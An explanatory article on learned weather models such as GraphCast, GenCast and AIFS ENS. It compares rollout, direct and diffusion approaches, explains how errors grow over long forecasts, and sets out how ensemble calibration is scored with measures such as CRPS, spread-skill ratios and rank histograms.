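# Autoregressive, direct and diffusion-based AI weather forecasting: error growth, ensembles and calibration

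## How a learned weather model makes a forecast

A learned weather model is a neural network that computes the coming state of the atmosphere from its recent states, using rules learned from decades of past weather. Conventional forecasting, called numerical weather prediction, uses a supercomputer to solve approximate physical equations for the motion and heating of the air. Learned models were far less accurate until about 2022. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) found in *WeatherBench 2*, a benchmark for global models, that Pangu-Weather (from Huawei) and GraphCast (from Google DeepMind) had errors comparable to or lower than those of the leading physics-based forecast on most standard measures.

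That leading forecast comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). One 15-day IFS run takes about 50 minutes on 64 large computing nodes, while GraphCast needs about a minute on a single chip. The difference matters most to forecasters who want fifty forecasts instead of one, as most do.

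### The atmosphere as an array of numbers

For example, GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), represents the atmosphere at one moment as an array of 84 × 720 × 1440 numbers. The grid has 720 latitudes and 1440 longitudes, with a point every 0.25 degrees, or roughly 28 kilometres at the equator. Each point has 84 quantities. Six describe the surface: air temperature at 2 metres, two components of wind at 10 metres, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature and precipitation. Another six (temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and geopotential) repeat on 13 pressure levels, which makes 6 + 6 × 13 = 84. A pressure level is a surface on which the air pressure has one fixed value, such as 500 hectopascals, and geopotential measures how high that surface lies.

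This comes to about 87 million numbers, which is still a coarse description. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives the size of the physics-based model's state as around a billion numbers, and even that model cannot resolve an individual cloud.

Observations do not cover all of the million evenly spaced points, so forecasting centres combine measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast from a physics-based model. This procedure is called data assimilation. Its result, the analysis, is a best estimate of the atmosphere at that moment and the starting point for the next forecast. A reanalysis applies the same procedure to old observations. ERA5, the reanalysis on which most learned models train, provides ECMWF's hourly estimates from January 1940 onwards, on a 31-kilometre grid with 137 levels up to a height of 80 kilometres. Most model builders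 start their training data in 1979.

ERA5 is therefore partly a model product, and is more accurate for some variables than for others. Rasp and colleagues warn that its rainfall sometimes differs a good deal from rain gauge measurements. Learned models also depend on a physics-based system for their starting state. In 2026 ECMWF prepared an upgrade that altered its analyses. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that starting the existing version of AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model, from the new analyses raised errors in 2-metre temperature by up to 20%. Further training on samples of the new analyses removed nearly all of the added error.

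### What one application does

GenCast takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state 12 hours earlier, and produces the state 12 hours ahead by predicting the change and adding it to the current state. It also receives inputs that don't need to be forecast, such as the land-sea mask, terrain height, time of day and time of year. Price and colleagues found that two input states work better than one because a single state describes the atmosphere incompletely.

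In training, the network forecasts the atmospheric state for a past date, a scoring formula compares the forecast with the ERA5 state for that date, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. This process repeats over many past dates and uses no equations of motion. The choice of scoring formula strongly affects both forecast blur and ensemble spread.

The model uses a 12-hour time step because ERA5 takes in observations in 12-hour windows. The differences between two states from the same window vary less than those between states from neighbouring windows. A 6-hour step only sometimes crosses a window boundary, so the network would have to learn two kinds of transition, whereas a 12-hour step always crosses one.

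### Reaching day 10

Models usually extend a forecast from 12 hours to ten days by rollout, repeatedly taking their own output as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps of 6 hours or 20 steps of 12 hours. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and combines them to use as few steps as possible, so a 31-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step. After the first few steps of any rollout, the model works entirely from its own earlier output, including its errors.

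A direct forecast avoids that by predicting the target time in a single application of the network. Rasp and Thuerey built such a network in 2021 for lead times of up to five days, on a very coarse grid of 5.625 degrees. The network has to learn five days of atmospheric evolution as a single mapping, which is much harder than learning six hours of it. Intermediate step lengths are also possible. *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes one model that runs at any step from 1 to 24 hours. With longer steps, its forecasts stayed better than climatology (what is usual for the place and season) for more days.

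A third approach, often listed with these two, is to learn a probability distribution over future states and draw samples from it. GenCast does this with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible weather state by refining it repeatedly. Starting from different noise produces a different forecast.

But sampling is no rival to the rollout, because GenCast is itself rolled out. It samples a state 12 hours ahead, feeds that sample back in, samples again, and after 30 rounds has a 15-day forecast. In symbols, with Xᵗ for the state after t steps, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of single steps:

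p(X¹, …, X³⁰ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = p(X¹ | X⁰, X⁻¹) × p(X² | X¹, X⁰) × … × p(X³⁰ | X²⁹, X²⁸)

An ensemble also doesn't require diffusion. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) present FGN, which produces varied forecasts by injecting noise into the network itself. FGN needs one pass per step and also runs as a rollout. Direct forecasts can be probabilistic too. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) argues for models that sample the weather at a long lead time in one step, and calls this an underexplored part of the design space.

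So a designer faces two separate choices, how to reach the lead time and how to represent uncertainty, and every combination exists.

| | A single forecast | Samples from a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather | GenCast, FGN, AIFS ENS (the ensemble version of AIFS) |
| Direct forecast | Rasp and Thuerey's network | The models in *Long-Range Distillation* |

A diffusion model's forecast errors at day 12 may come from the diffusion process or from feeding the model's output back in as input 24 times, so it helps to consider the two separately.

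### Why forecasts fail

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two atmospheric states that differ only slightly grow apart until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season (the "butterfly effect"). While the differences are small, they grow in proportion to their size, so halving the starting error halves the error a day later. Once the differences are large, they interact and the growth is no longer proportional. Eventually, a forecast provides no information beyond climatology.

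Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes can be predicted at most around 15 days ahead, even with a nearly perfect system, compared with a practical limit of about 10 days for current systems. Better models and better starting states could each supply about half of the five-day difference. These estimates come from physics-based simulations. Slower patterns, and averages over a week or more, can stay partly predictable for longer.

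One source of the errors that chaos amplifies is the starting state. Observations are incomplete and each carries some error, so the analysis is always a little wrong. The designers of the earliest ECMWF ensembles assumed that this was the dominant problem. They had evidence for this, because when two centres' forecasts disagreed, the cause was usually a difference between their analyses rather than their models.

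The model itself is another source of uncertainty. It is trained on a finite number of past days, and training finds good weights but never the ideal ones. Alet and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty epistemic. To represent it, they train four copies of FGN from different random initial weights and pool the forecasts. Differences between the copies' forecasts show where the training data did not determine a single answer.

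The remaining source of error is whatever the grid leaves out. Two atmospheres could match on all 87 million numbers and still differ between the grid points, say in where a thunderstorm is forming. Twelve hours later they would differ on the grid too. No function of the grid values could predict which of the two outcomes will follow, so for the model the difference amounts to chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. More training data cannot remove it, though a finer grid or extra variables might reduce it. Even a perfect 12-hour model with a perfect starting analysis should therefore give a range of answers.

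### How IFS ENS makes an ensemble

Forecasters use ensembles because a single forecast gives no indication of how far to trust it. If 45 of 50 members predict that a storm will reach land, the forecaster can report that agreement, and if the members scatter, the forecaster can report that the outcome is uncertain. ECMWF has run an ensemble operationally since 1992. Its current system, IFS ENS, runs 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control out to day 15, starting from 00 and 12 UTC each day.

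The hard part is choosing the perturbations. With fifty members and a billion dimensions, purely random disturbances would mostly miss the few directions in which errors grow fast. The members would then stay close together and suggest a confidence that nobody has earned. ECMWF combines two methods to avoid this. It runs its data assimilation 50 times with random noise added to the observations, matched to their known error, and uses the differences among the resulting analyses. On their own these have not given a reliable ensemble. So ECMWF adds singular vectors, which are the disturbances that will grow most over the next 48 hours. The leading one is the disturbance x that makes the ratio

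‖Mx‖ / ‖x‖

as large as possible, where M carries a small disturbance forward along the forecast and the bars measure its energy. Each member gets a different random mixture of the leading 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, plus a few for selected tropical areas.

The IFS ensemble also varies the physics. The IFS uses approximate formulas to represent processes too small for the grid, such as convection and turbulence. Since November 2024 ECMWF has varied 27 uncertain quantities in these formulas with random patterns that stretch over 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres and persist for days to weeks. A learned model can start from the IFS's perturbed states, as several do, but it has no such formulas to perturb, so any randomness during the forecast has to come from noise fed to the network.

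### Two standard measures of error

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the miss. For a forecast f and the analysis o that later verifies it,

RMSE = √( average of w · (f − o)² )

where the average runs over all grid points and forecast dates, and the weight w corrects for the crowding of grid points towards the poles. It has the units of the variable, such as degrees or metres per second, and lower is better.

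The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether the forecast has its highs and lows in the right places. Subtract the climatological value c from both sides, so that f′ = f − c and o′ = o − c, and correlate what is left over the map:

ACC = Σ w f′ o′ / √( Σ w f′² · Σ w o′² )

An anomaly correlation of 1 means a perfect pattern and 0 means no relation. Without subtracting the climatological average, every forecast would score well simply for having the poles colder than the tropics. By convention, 0.6 is the limit of useful skill. Below it, the predicted positions of large weather systems no longer help a forecaster. ECMWF acknowledges in an older guide (2015) that this threshold is empirical. In ECMWF's current verification, the control forecast falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and the average of the ensemble members around day 10.

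If forecast anomalies are on average as large as real ones, with typical size A, and there is no overall bias, then RMSE and ACC are related by RMSE² = 2A²(1 − ACC). At an ACC of 0.5, the RMSE equals A, the same as forecasting climatology every day. At an ACC of 0, it is √2 · A, or 41% higher. A realistic forecast that has lost all its skill therefore has a higher RMSE than one that always predicts the average. This is the source of much of the blur in learned models.

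### Where AI ensembles stand in late 2026

ECMWF has run a learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, operationally since July 2025 and moved it to version 2 on 12 May 2026. It produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each a 15-day rollout in 6-hour steps on a grid of about 31 kilometres. According to ECMWF, at launch it ran more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy.

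Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, compared the first version of AIFS ENS with IFS ENS over a year and found improvements of up to 25% for upper-air variables. IFS ENS remained better for wind speed at 10 metres and for temperature high in the atmosphere. IFS ENS still runs alongside AIFS ENS, which still starts from IFS ENS analyses. In November 2026, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described a real-time trial that avoids this dependence by making forecasts directly from observations. On 4 December, Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, announced experimental learned forecasts that reach six weeks ahead.

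## How ensemble forecasts are scored

A single outcome can neither confirm nor refute a forecast probability, so judging an ensemble requires comparing many forecasts with the weather that followed. An ensemble is calibrated if its forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

### Calibration and two kinds of sharpness

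Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of November days in some town. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day that month is calibrated, but this climatological forecast doesn't show which days are more likely to be wet.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters make their distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated. They illustrate the principle with a simulation. Each day, a random number μ, with mean 0 and variance 1, represents everything a forecaster could know about the weather. The weather is another random number, with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that distribution, while a climatological forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 simulated days,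 both forecasters' 90% intervals contained the outcome about 90% of the time, but the ideal forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster's.

Sharpness here means distribution sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast probability distribution. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on what happened. Meteorologists also use "sharpness" for field sharpness, a realistic amount of fine detail in a single forecast map. An ensemble can have either kind without the other. For example, fifty realistically detailed maps that each put a storm in a different place have field sharpness but a broad distribution, while fifty almost identical smooth maps have a narrow distribution but no field sharpness.

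### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines calibration and distribution sharpness in one number. It has the units of the variable, and lower is better. If F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and y is the observed value, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(z) − 1[z ≥ y] )² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 0 for values of z below the observation and 1 from the observation upwards. At any one threshold, say 20 degrees, the squared bracket is the Brier score, a standard score for yes-or-no events such as "no warmer than 20 degrees". The integral adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds.

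For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_N, the integral equals

CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term of the CRPS is the average distance from the members to the observation, and the second is half the average distance between members. With one member, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

The CRPS is a "proper" score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by issuing the true distribution. Although the formula subtracts the distance between members, scattering them too widely worsens the score because it increases the first term by more than the second. In the simulation by Gneiting and his colleagues, the ideal forecaster scored 0.56 and the climatological forecaster 0.78, although both were calibrated.

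If three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the observation is 21, their distances to the observation are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.667. The double sum covers nine pairs, including each member paired with itself, and comes to 16. Dividing by 2N² = 18 gives 0.889, so the CRPS is 1.667 − 0.889 = 0.778 degrees. The integral gives the same answer. The forecast probability is wrong by 1/3 between 18 and 20 degrees, by 2/3 between 20 and 21, and by 1/3 between 21 and 22, so the score is 2 × 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 7/9 ≈ 0.778.

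Pairing a member with itself always gives a distance of zero, so these pairs make the members seem closer together than they are. The fair CRPS corrects for this by dividing the double sum by 2N(N − 1) instead of 2N². In the example, this gives 16/12 = 1.333, so the fair score is 1.667 − 1.333 = 0.333 degrees.

The correction matters most for small ensembles. If an ensemble's N members come from the true distribution, its ordinary CRPS is on average 1 + 1/N times that of an infinitely large ensemble, so it is a third higher with three members and 2% higher with fifty. The fair score has the same average at every ensemble size. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Lima, Koukoula and colleagues, 2026) uses the fair score to compare a three-member physics-based ensemble with fifty-member ensembles from a diffusion model.

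The fair CRPS assumes that ensemble members are independent draws. FGN's 56 members come from four networks, 14 from each, so Alet and colleagues reported the ordinary CRPS instead. Some models train on the almost fair CRPS, a blend of the two formulas.

A poor CRPS can mean that the ensemble is biased, too broad or too narrow, or that one member is wildly wrong. Forecasters can't tell which from the score alone, so they also use other measures.

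### Spread and error

The most common of these is the spread-skill ratio, which compares the spread of an ensemble with the error of its mean. The two should match if the truth behaves like one more member, meaning that swapping it with any member would leave all the statistics unchanged. Statisticians call the truth and the members exchangeable in that case. The truth and the N members then have the same long-run mean and the same variance σ², and any two of them have the same covariance c.

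Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, set out what follows. The average variance within the ensemble, computed with N − 1 in the denominator, is

E[spread²] = σ² − c

The ensemble mean has variance [σ² + (N − 1)c]/N and covariance c with the truth, so its average squared error is

E[error²] = [σ² + (N − 1)c]/N + σ² − 2c = ((N + 1)/N) · (σ² − c)

Dividing one result by the other gives

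E[error²] = ((N + 1)/N) · E[spread²]

The extra 1/N arises because the mean of a finite number of members misses the centre of the distribution by a little. The truth misses the centre too, and the two misses add up. The spread-skill ratio corrects for this:

spread-skill ratio = √((N + 1)/N) · spread / RMSE of the ensemble mean

Researchers who compute the variance with N in the denominator use the factor √((N + 1)/(N − 1)) instead. This factor is 1.41 for three members but only 1.02 for fifty, so without it Lima and colleagues would have heavily penalised their smallest ensemble. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) reports that ensemble size no longer biases the ratio once the factor is applied.

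A ratio below 1 normally means that the ensemble is underdispersive, with too little spread for its errors, and a ratio above 1 normally means that it is overdispersive. But bias also lowers the ratio. If every member is two degrees too cold, the bias adds to the error without changing the spread, so the ensemble looks underdispersive even if its spread is right.

### What a ratio of 1 can hide

If observations and ensemble members are interchangeable, the spread-skill ratio is 1, but many other ensembles also have a ratio of 1. A ratio close to 1 is therefore not enough to show interchangeability, although *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes an ensemble model from NVIDIA, treats it as a sign of it.

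One reason is that averaging can hide regional differences. Suppose the error is 2 degrees everywhere, while the spread is 2.4 degrees over half the globe and 1.5 degrees over the other half. The ratios of spread to error are then 1.2 and 0.75. The global ratio uses the average variance, (2.4² + 1.5²)/2 ≈ 4.0, so the global spread is about 2 degrees and the ratio is about 1.

The same thing happens in real ensembles. In *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, Leutbecher (2009) sorted winter forecasts of 500 hPa height in the northern mid-latitudes into 20 groups by spread, and compared spread with error in each group. In one-day forecasts, the ECMWF, British and US ensembles had too much spread where their spread was large and too little where it was small. The Canadian ensemble had the most reliable spread of the four, but its mean had the largest errors, so it was not the most skilful.

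Errors can also cancel at a single place. Dirkson and Buehner simulated an ensemble whose departures from normal correlated well with the real ones but were twice as large. In units of the real standard deviation, their formulas give a spread of 0.63 and an error of 1.0, so the ensemble looks underdispersive. Halving every departure from normal corrects the problem and cuts both the spread and the error to 0.32. Adding random noise to the members also brought spread and error into line, but it made the forecasts even more extreme.

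Dirkson and Buehner found a related problem in Canada's operational ensemble. In five-day summer forecasts of temperature about 800 metres up, spread matched error over much of the southeastern United States after they removed the bias. But the members varied too much over the season and gave too high a probability of temperatures in the top 5%. They recommend checking separately whether the forecasts have the right mean, variance and correlations.

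### Rank histograms

A rank histogram shows how often the observation falls at each position among the ensemble members when they are sorted from lowest to highest. An ensemble of N members has N + 1 possible positions, including below the lowest member and above the highest. If the observation is statistically indistinguishable from the members, each position is equally likely and the histogram is flat. With fifty members, each of the 51 positions should contain about 2% of the cases.

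A U-shaped histogram means observations fall at or beyond the edges of the ensemble too often, usually because the ensemble has too little spread. A dome-shaped histogram indicates too much spread. A sloped histogram indicates bias. For example, if the members are too cold, observations fall near the top of the ensemble too often and the histogram rises to the right.

The shape of the histogram can also mislead. A U shape may come from pooling a region where the ensemble is too warm with one where it is too cold. And a flat histogram doesn't prove that each day's forecast is calibrated, as Gneiting and his colleagues showed with an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. In it, a forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One always forecasts too high, another too low, and the third makes the distribution too wide. Every forecast is flawed, but the flaws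 cancel out and the histogram is almost flat. The CRPS is worse, though, at 0.61 compared with 0.56 for the ideal forecaster.

### From single points to whole maps

The measures above, when applied at each grid point separately, test marginal distributions, which are the probabilities for one variable at one place and time. A joint distribution gives the probabilities for many variables and places together. If two towns each have a 50% chance of rain, the chance of rain in both could be anything from 0 to 50%, and it cannot be calculated from the marginal distributions alone. Such joint probabilities matter for flood planning across a whole river basin.

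ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025) illustrates the difference with an invented ten-day forecast of river flow. Its 11 members disagree on the day of the flood peak but roughly agree on the total volume of water. The guide then rearranges the same numbers into 11 artificial members, with the highest value from each day in one, the second highest in another, and so on. Both ensembles contain the same values on each day, so their daily CRPS is identical. But the CRPS for total flow over the ten days is 127 cubic metres per second for the original ensemble and 438 for the artificial one. The artificial members range from ten days of low water to ten days of flood, and none of the original members predicted either extreme.

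Researchers can test a joint distribution by scoring quantities that depend on several values at once. Alet and colleagues compute the CRPS for averages and maxima over areas 120 to 3,828 kilometres across, and for wind speed, which depends on both horizontal wind components. The energy score tests the joint distribution more directly. It has the same form as the CRPS but uses the distance between whole sets of values instead of single values. It becomes noisy with many variables, so it then needs much more data.

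Measuring the sharpness of a field requires a different tool, the power spectrum, which splits a map into waves of different lengths and gives the variance at each wavelength. If the forecast maps have less variance than the analysis at short wavelengths, they are blurred, and if they have more, they contain spurious small-scale noise. The comparison has to use individual members, because averaging their maps removes detail wherever they disagree, even in a perfect ensemble. Lima and colleagues reduce the result to one number by adding up the differences between the two spectra for each member, then averaging over the members.

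Spectra contain no information about position. A forecast that puts every storm in the wrong place can have a perfect spectrum, and so can random noise with the right variance at each wavelength but no recognisable fronts. Alet and colleagues call spectra a standard but imperfect measure of physical plausibility.

Shuffling the values among the members of a good ensemble, independently at each grid point, would show that the two kinds of sharpness are distinct. The spread, spread-skill ratio, rank histogram and CRPS at each point would stay exactly the same, but every map would turn to speckle and its power spectrum would change greatly.

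| Measure | Calibration | Distribution sharpness | Field sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | No | Yes | No |
| Spread-skill ratio | Yes, on average | No | No |
| Rank histogram | Yes, on average | No | No |
| CRPS at single points | Yes | Yes | Only where blur alters the probabilities at a point |
| CRPS of area averages and maxima | Yes, for those quantities | Yes, for those quantities | Partly |
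| Power spectrum of members | No | No | Yes |

### What counts as the truth

All these measures except spread require the true state of the atmosphere, which nobody has observed completely. Researchers therefore substitute ERA5, a forecasting centre's own analysis or station readings. Each of these has errors, which can change a forecast's measured error without changing its spread.

A thermometer reading includes instrument error and local effects that a grid cell 28 kilometres wide cannot represent. If the spread and the true forecast error are both 1 degree, and the readings have an independent error of 0.75 degrees, the measured error is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 degrees, and the spread-skill ratio falls from 1 to 0.8 even though the ensemble is calibrated. When the spread and true error have grown to 4 degrees, the same observation error gives a ratio of 0.98. Subtracting the observation-error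 variance from the squared measured error corrects for this, if that variance is known.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, 2026) tested an ensemble that makes forecasts directly from observations. When they scored it against ERA5 at day 1, the two outermost positions of its rank histograms together held 3.1% to 5.5% of cases, depending on the variable; the ideal is 4%. Against station temperatures, they held 6% to 8%. Almeida and colleagues had tuned the station version of the model separately, so the choice of reference data may not explain the whole difference.

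The measured error can also be too small when forecasts are scored against an analysis. A centre's analyses and forecasts rely on the same model, so they may share errors that cancel in the comparison. If a different analysis is used, the difference between the two analyses counts as forecast error. This matters most at short lead times, when forecast errors are similar in size to the differences between analyses. Almeida and colleagues report an average spread-skill ratio of 1.24 for IFS ENS at day 1 against ERA5, and 1.97 for 2-metre temperature. The ratios against ECMWF's own analysis differed most from the ERA5 ratios at short lead times.

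Scoring forecasts against a smooth analysis makes them look better than they are. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that produces analyses from observations. The humidity fields in these analyses have less fine detail than those in ERA5. The paper scores three ensembles against ERA5 and then against the network's own analyses. For humidity at 700 hPa, the switch improved all three scores by as much as shortening the lead time by 12 to 24 hours would, although the forecasts were the same. The scores hardly changed for geopotential at 500 hPa, which has little fine detail.

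The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is proper only if all systems are scored against the same truth. Otherwise, a forecaster could issue climatology with complete certainty, also use climatology as the truth, and get a perfect CRPS of zero. The World Meteorological Organization's standard is to score each physics-based model against its own analysis, but Gupta and colleagues argue that this is misleading for learned systems that produce blurry analyses. They recommend a common reference that does not come from a machine-learning system.

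Scoring all systems against the same reference can also favor one of them. Forecasts that start from ERA5 have an advantage when scored against ERA5, and it is largest in the first 48 hours. To avoid giving GenCast this advantage, Price and colleagues scored it against ERA5 and IFS ENS against ECMWF's operational analysis, so the two systems had different references. Alet and colleagues later scored both against the operational analysis for 2023, using a version of GenCast adapted to that analysis, and GenCast still scored better.

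## How errors accumulate when a model is fed its own output

In a ten-day rollout of six-hour steps, 39 of the 40 inputs contain errors from the model's earlier steps. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (Cai and Lin, 2026) derives a rule for how these errors build up.

### The error recurrence

Let xₜ be the true state of the atmosphere after t steps and g its true evolution over one step, so that xₜ = g(xₜ₋₁). The model f starts the same step from its own previous output, which differs from the truth by an error eₜ₋₁. After the step, the error is

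eₜ = f(xₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₁) − g(xₜ₋₁)

If eₜ₋₁ is small, f(xₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₁) is close to f(xₜ₋₁) + F eₜ₋₁. Here F is the model's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. The difference f(xₜ₋₁) − g(xₜ₋₁) is the error the model would make from a perfect input, called the one-step error εₜ. F is the sum of the atmosphere's own Jacobian G and the model's distortion of it, D, so

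eₜ ≈ (G + D) eₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The new error is therefore the old error, transformed by the dynamics as the model represents them, plus a fresh one-step error. Applying the rule n times gives

eₙ ≈ P(0) e₀ + P(1) ε₁ + … + P(n−1) εₙ₋₁ + εₙ

where P(i) is the product of the matrices G + D for all the steps after step i. The first term comes from the error in the starting analysis. Cai and Lin leave it out because they treat ERA5 as the truth.

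The derivation assumes that the present state on the grid determines the next one. In practice, the next state also depends on detail between the grid points. The effect of that detail becomes part of ε, so the one-step error never reaches zero.

### A worked example

Suppose that small errors double every two days and that the model reproduces this growth exactly, so D is zero. Each six-hour step then multiplies the existing error by a = 2^(1/8) ≈ 1.091, and 40 steps multiply it by 32. Suppose also that the starting state is perfect and every step adds an error of the same size ε.

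If the new errors all point the same way, as in a model that makes the air slightly too warm at every step, they add up directly:

eₙ = ε (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = ε (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

For 40 steps this is 31/0.0905, or about 342 times ε. The first two days of steps contribute just over half of it, because their errors have the longest time to grow. If the new errors are independent of one another, their variances add up instead:

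eₙ = ε √( (a²ⁿ − 1) / (a² − 1) )

This gives about 74 times ε. With 24-hour steps, a is √2 ≈ 1.414 and n is 10.

| | 40 steps of 6 hours | 10 steps of 24 hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned errors | 342 ε | 75 ε | 4.6 |
| Independent errors | 74 ε | 32 ε | 2.3 |

The 24-hour model has its own, larger ε. Its error at day 10 is smaller than the six-hour model's if that ε is less than about 4.6 times the six-hour one for aligned errors, or 2.3 times for independent errors. The six-hour model's error reaches these same multiples of its ε after its first four steps, since 1 + a + a² + a³ ≈ 4.6 for aligned errors. So in this example, the model with the smaller error after one day also has the smaller error after ten. Faster growth changes the ratios only a little. If errors double every day, roughly the rate Gupta and colleagues give for the atmosphere, the ratios are 5.3 and 2.7.

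The multiplication holds only while errors are small. An aligned one-step error of only 0.4% of the typical anomaly would raise a realistic forecast's error to its ceiling, about 1.4 times that anomaly, by day 10.

In real models, the length of the time step seems to make little difference to accuracy over a wide range. For GEM-3, the variable-step model in *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting*, steps of 3 to 24 hours gave broadly similar scores over 15 days. With one-hour steps, errors built up noticeably from day 2, and the forecasts were worse than climatology by day 10, after about 240 steps. With 24-hour steps, they stayed better than climatology for about three months, or about 90 steps. A one-hour step adds less error than a 24-hour step, but much more than 1/24 as much.

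The balance also depends on how much the model is trained. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), after the same number of training updates, the day-5 error in the height of the 500 hPa surface was 32 metres for a model with daily steps and 42 metres for a six-hourly version. With its full training, the six-hourly version made better weather forecasts, but each pass through the data took four times as much computing.

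Longer steps may also help even when the number of steps is the same. Parthipan, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps*, ran diffusion models of the ocean for 4,700 steps each, so every model received its own output equally often. The models with 28-day and 84-day steps kept sea surface temperatures near their expected range. The 7-day model drifted to a minimum of about −65 °C, and the 1-day model quickly became unstable. Parthipan and colleagues argue that similar ocean states lead to quite different ones a month later, and that training on such cases keeps a network from becoming overconfident.

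### Chaotic growth and training mismatch

In the recurrence, G is a property of the atmosphere that a good model should reproduce. A model that amplified differences less than the atmosphere does might have lower errors, but its ensemble members would stay too close together. The faults to remove are D and the avoidable part of ε.

Gupta and colleagues apply the same split to the error's growth rate. In their formula, the error grows in proportion to e^((λ + δλ)t), where λ is the atmosphere's own rate and δλ is what the model adds. They point out that smoothing can make δλ negative, which lowers the measured error without making the model more faithful.

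Training mismatch affects error growth through D. A model trained on single steps receives only real analyses as input, so it learns what to do with real states, but training hardly constrains how its output changes when the input departs from them in ways that real states never do. From the second step of a rollout onwards, the input contains such departures, a problem machine-learning researchers call exposure bias. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a visible case, in which spurious ripples about 100 kilometres long appear in the forecasts and strengthen with lead time. The paper suggests that they come from conversions between the latitude-longitude grid and the model's internal mesh, which happen at every step.

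Unfamiliar input may not be the only cause of error growth. *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (2026) argues that when the input omits part of the true state, as a weather grid does, single-step training does not determine which model is best to run repeatedly. Even a perfect single-step score would then not fully determine how the model behaves over a rollout.

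The total error of a forecast doesn't show whether it came from the initial error, e₀, or from the model. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted 36 GraphCast forecasts from 2017 in hindsight so that they followed ERA5 for ten days. Adjusting only the starting state reduced the forecast loss by 79%, adjusting only the model's weights reduced it by 76%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. A change to e₀ can evidently substitute for a change to the model, and vice versa.

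Vonich and Hakim then gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, whose error fell by only 14%. Much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's faults. When they kept only the changes that helped both models, error fell by 31% for GraphCast and 21% for Pangu-Weather. This doesn't prove that the new starting states are closer to the real atmosphere, since the two models may share errors.

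### Cai and Lin's experiment

Cai and Lin argue that mismatch drives error growth through a feedback loop, in which each error makes the next input less like the model's training data and so leads to a larger error. They tested this idea with Aurora, a global model from Microsoft, which they adapted to a region of 140 × 180 grid points around Taiwan. They trained it on ERA5 data from 2013 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2023.

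Cai and Lin first compared the rollout with an approximated direct forecast, whose errors grew much more slowly for both 2-metre temperature and geopotential at 500 hPa. They conclude that fed-back errors are a primary cause of the rollout's loss of skill. But a network trained to minimise its error at a long lead time also learns to blend the possible outcomes, which lowers the error by itself, so the gap between the two forecasts' errors probably overstates the harm done by feedback.

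A small classifier trained to tell real ERA5 states from the model's one-hour forecasts was correct almost 100% of the time, even though the forecasts looked right to experts. The classifier worked on embeddings, the internal summaries that Aurora's encoder makes of each state.

Finally they measured how far the forecasts drift from real weather at longer lead times, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the embeddings for real states (r) and predicted states (p):

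FID = ‖μᵣ − μₚ‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σₚ − 2(ΣᵣΣₚ)^(1/2) )

| Lead time (hours) | 6 | 24 | 96 | 132 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, 2-metre temperature (°C) | 0.60 | 1.06 | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.61 |
| Mean absolute error, temperature at 850 hPa (°C) | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.13 | 2.50 | 2.79 |
| FID | 0.007 | 0.085 | 0.552 | 0.868 | 1.105 |

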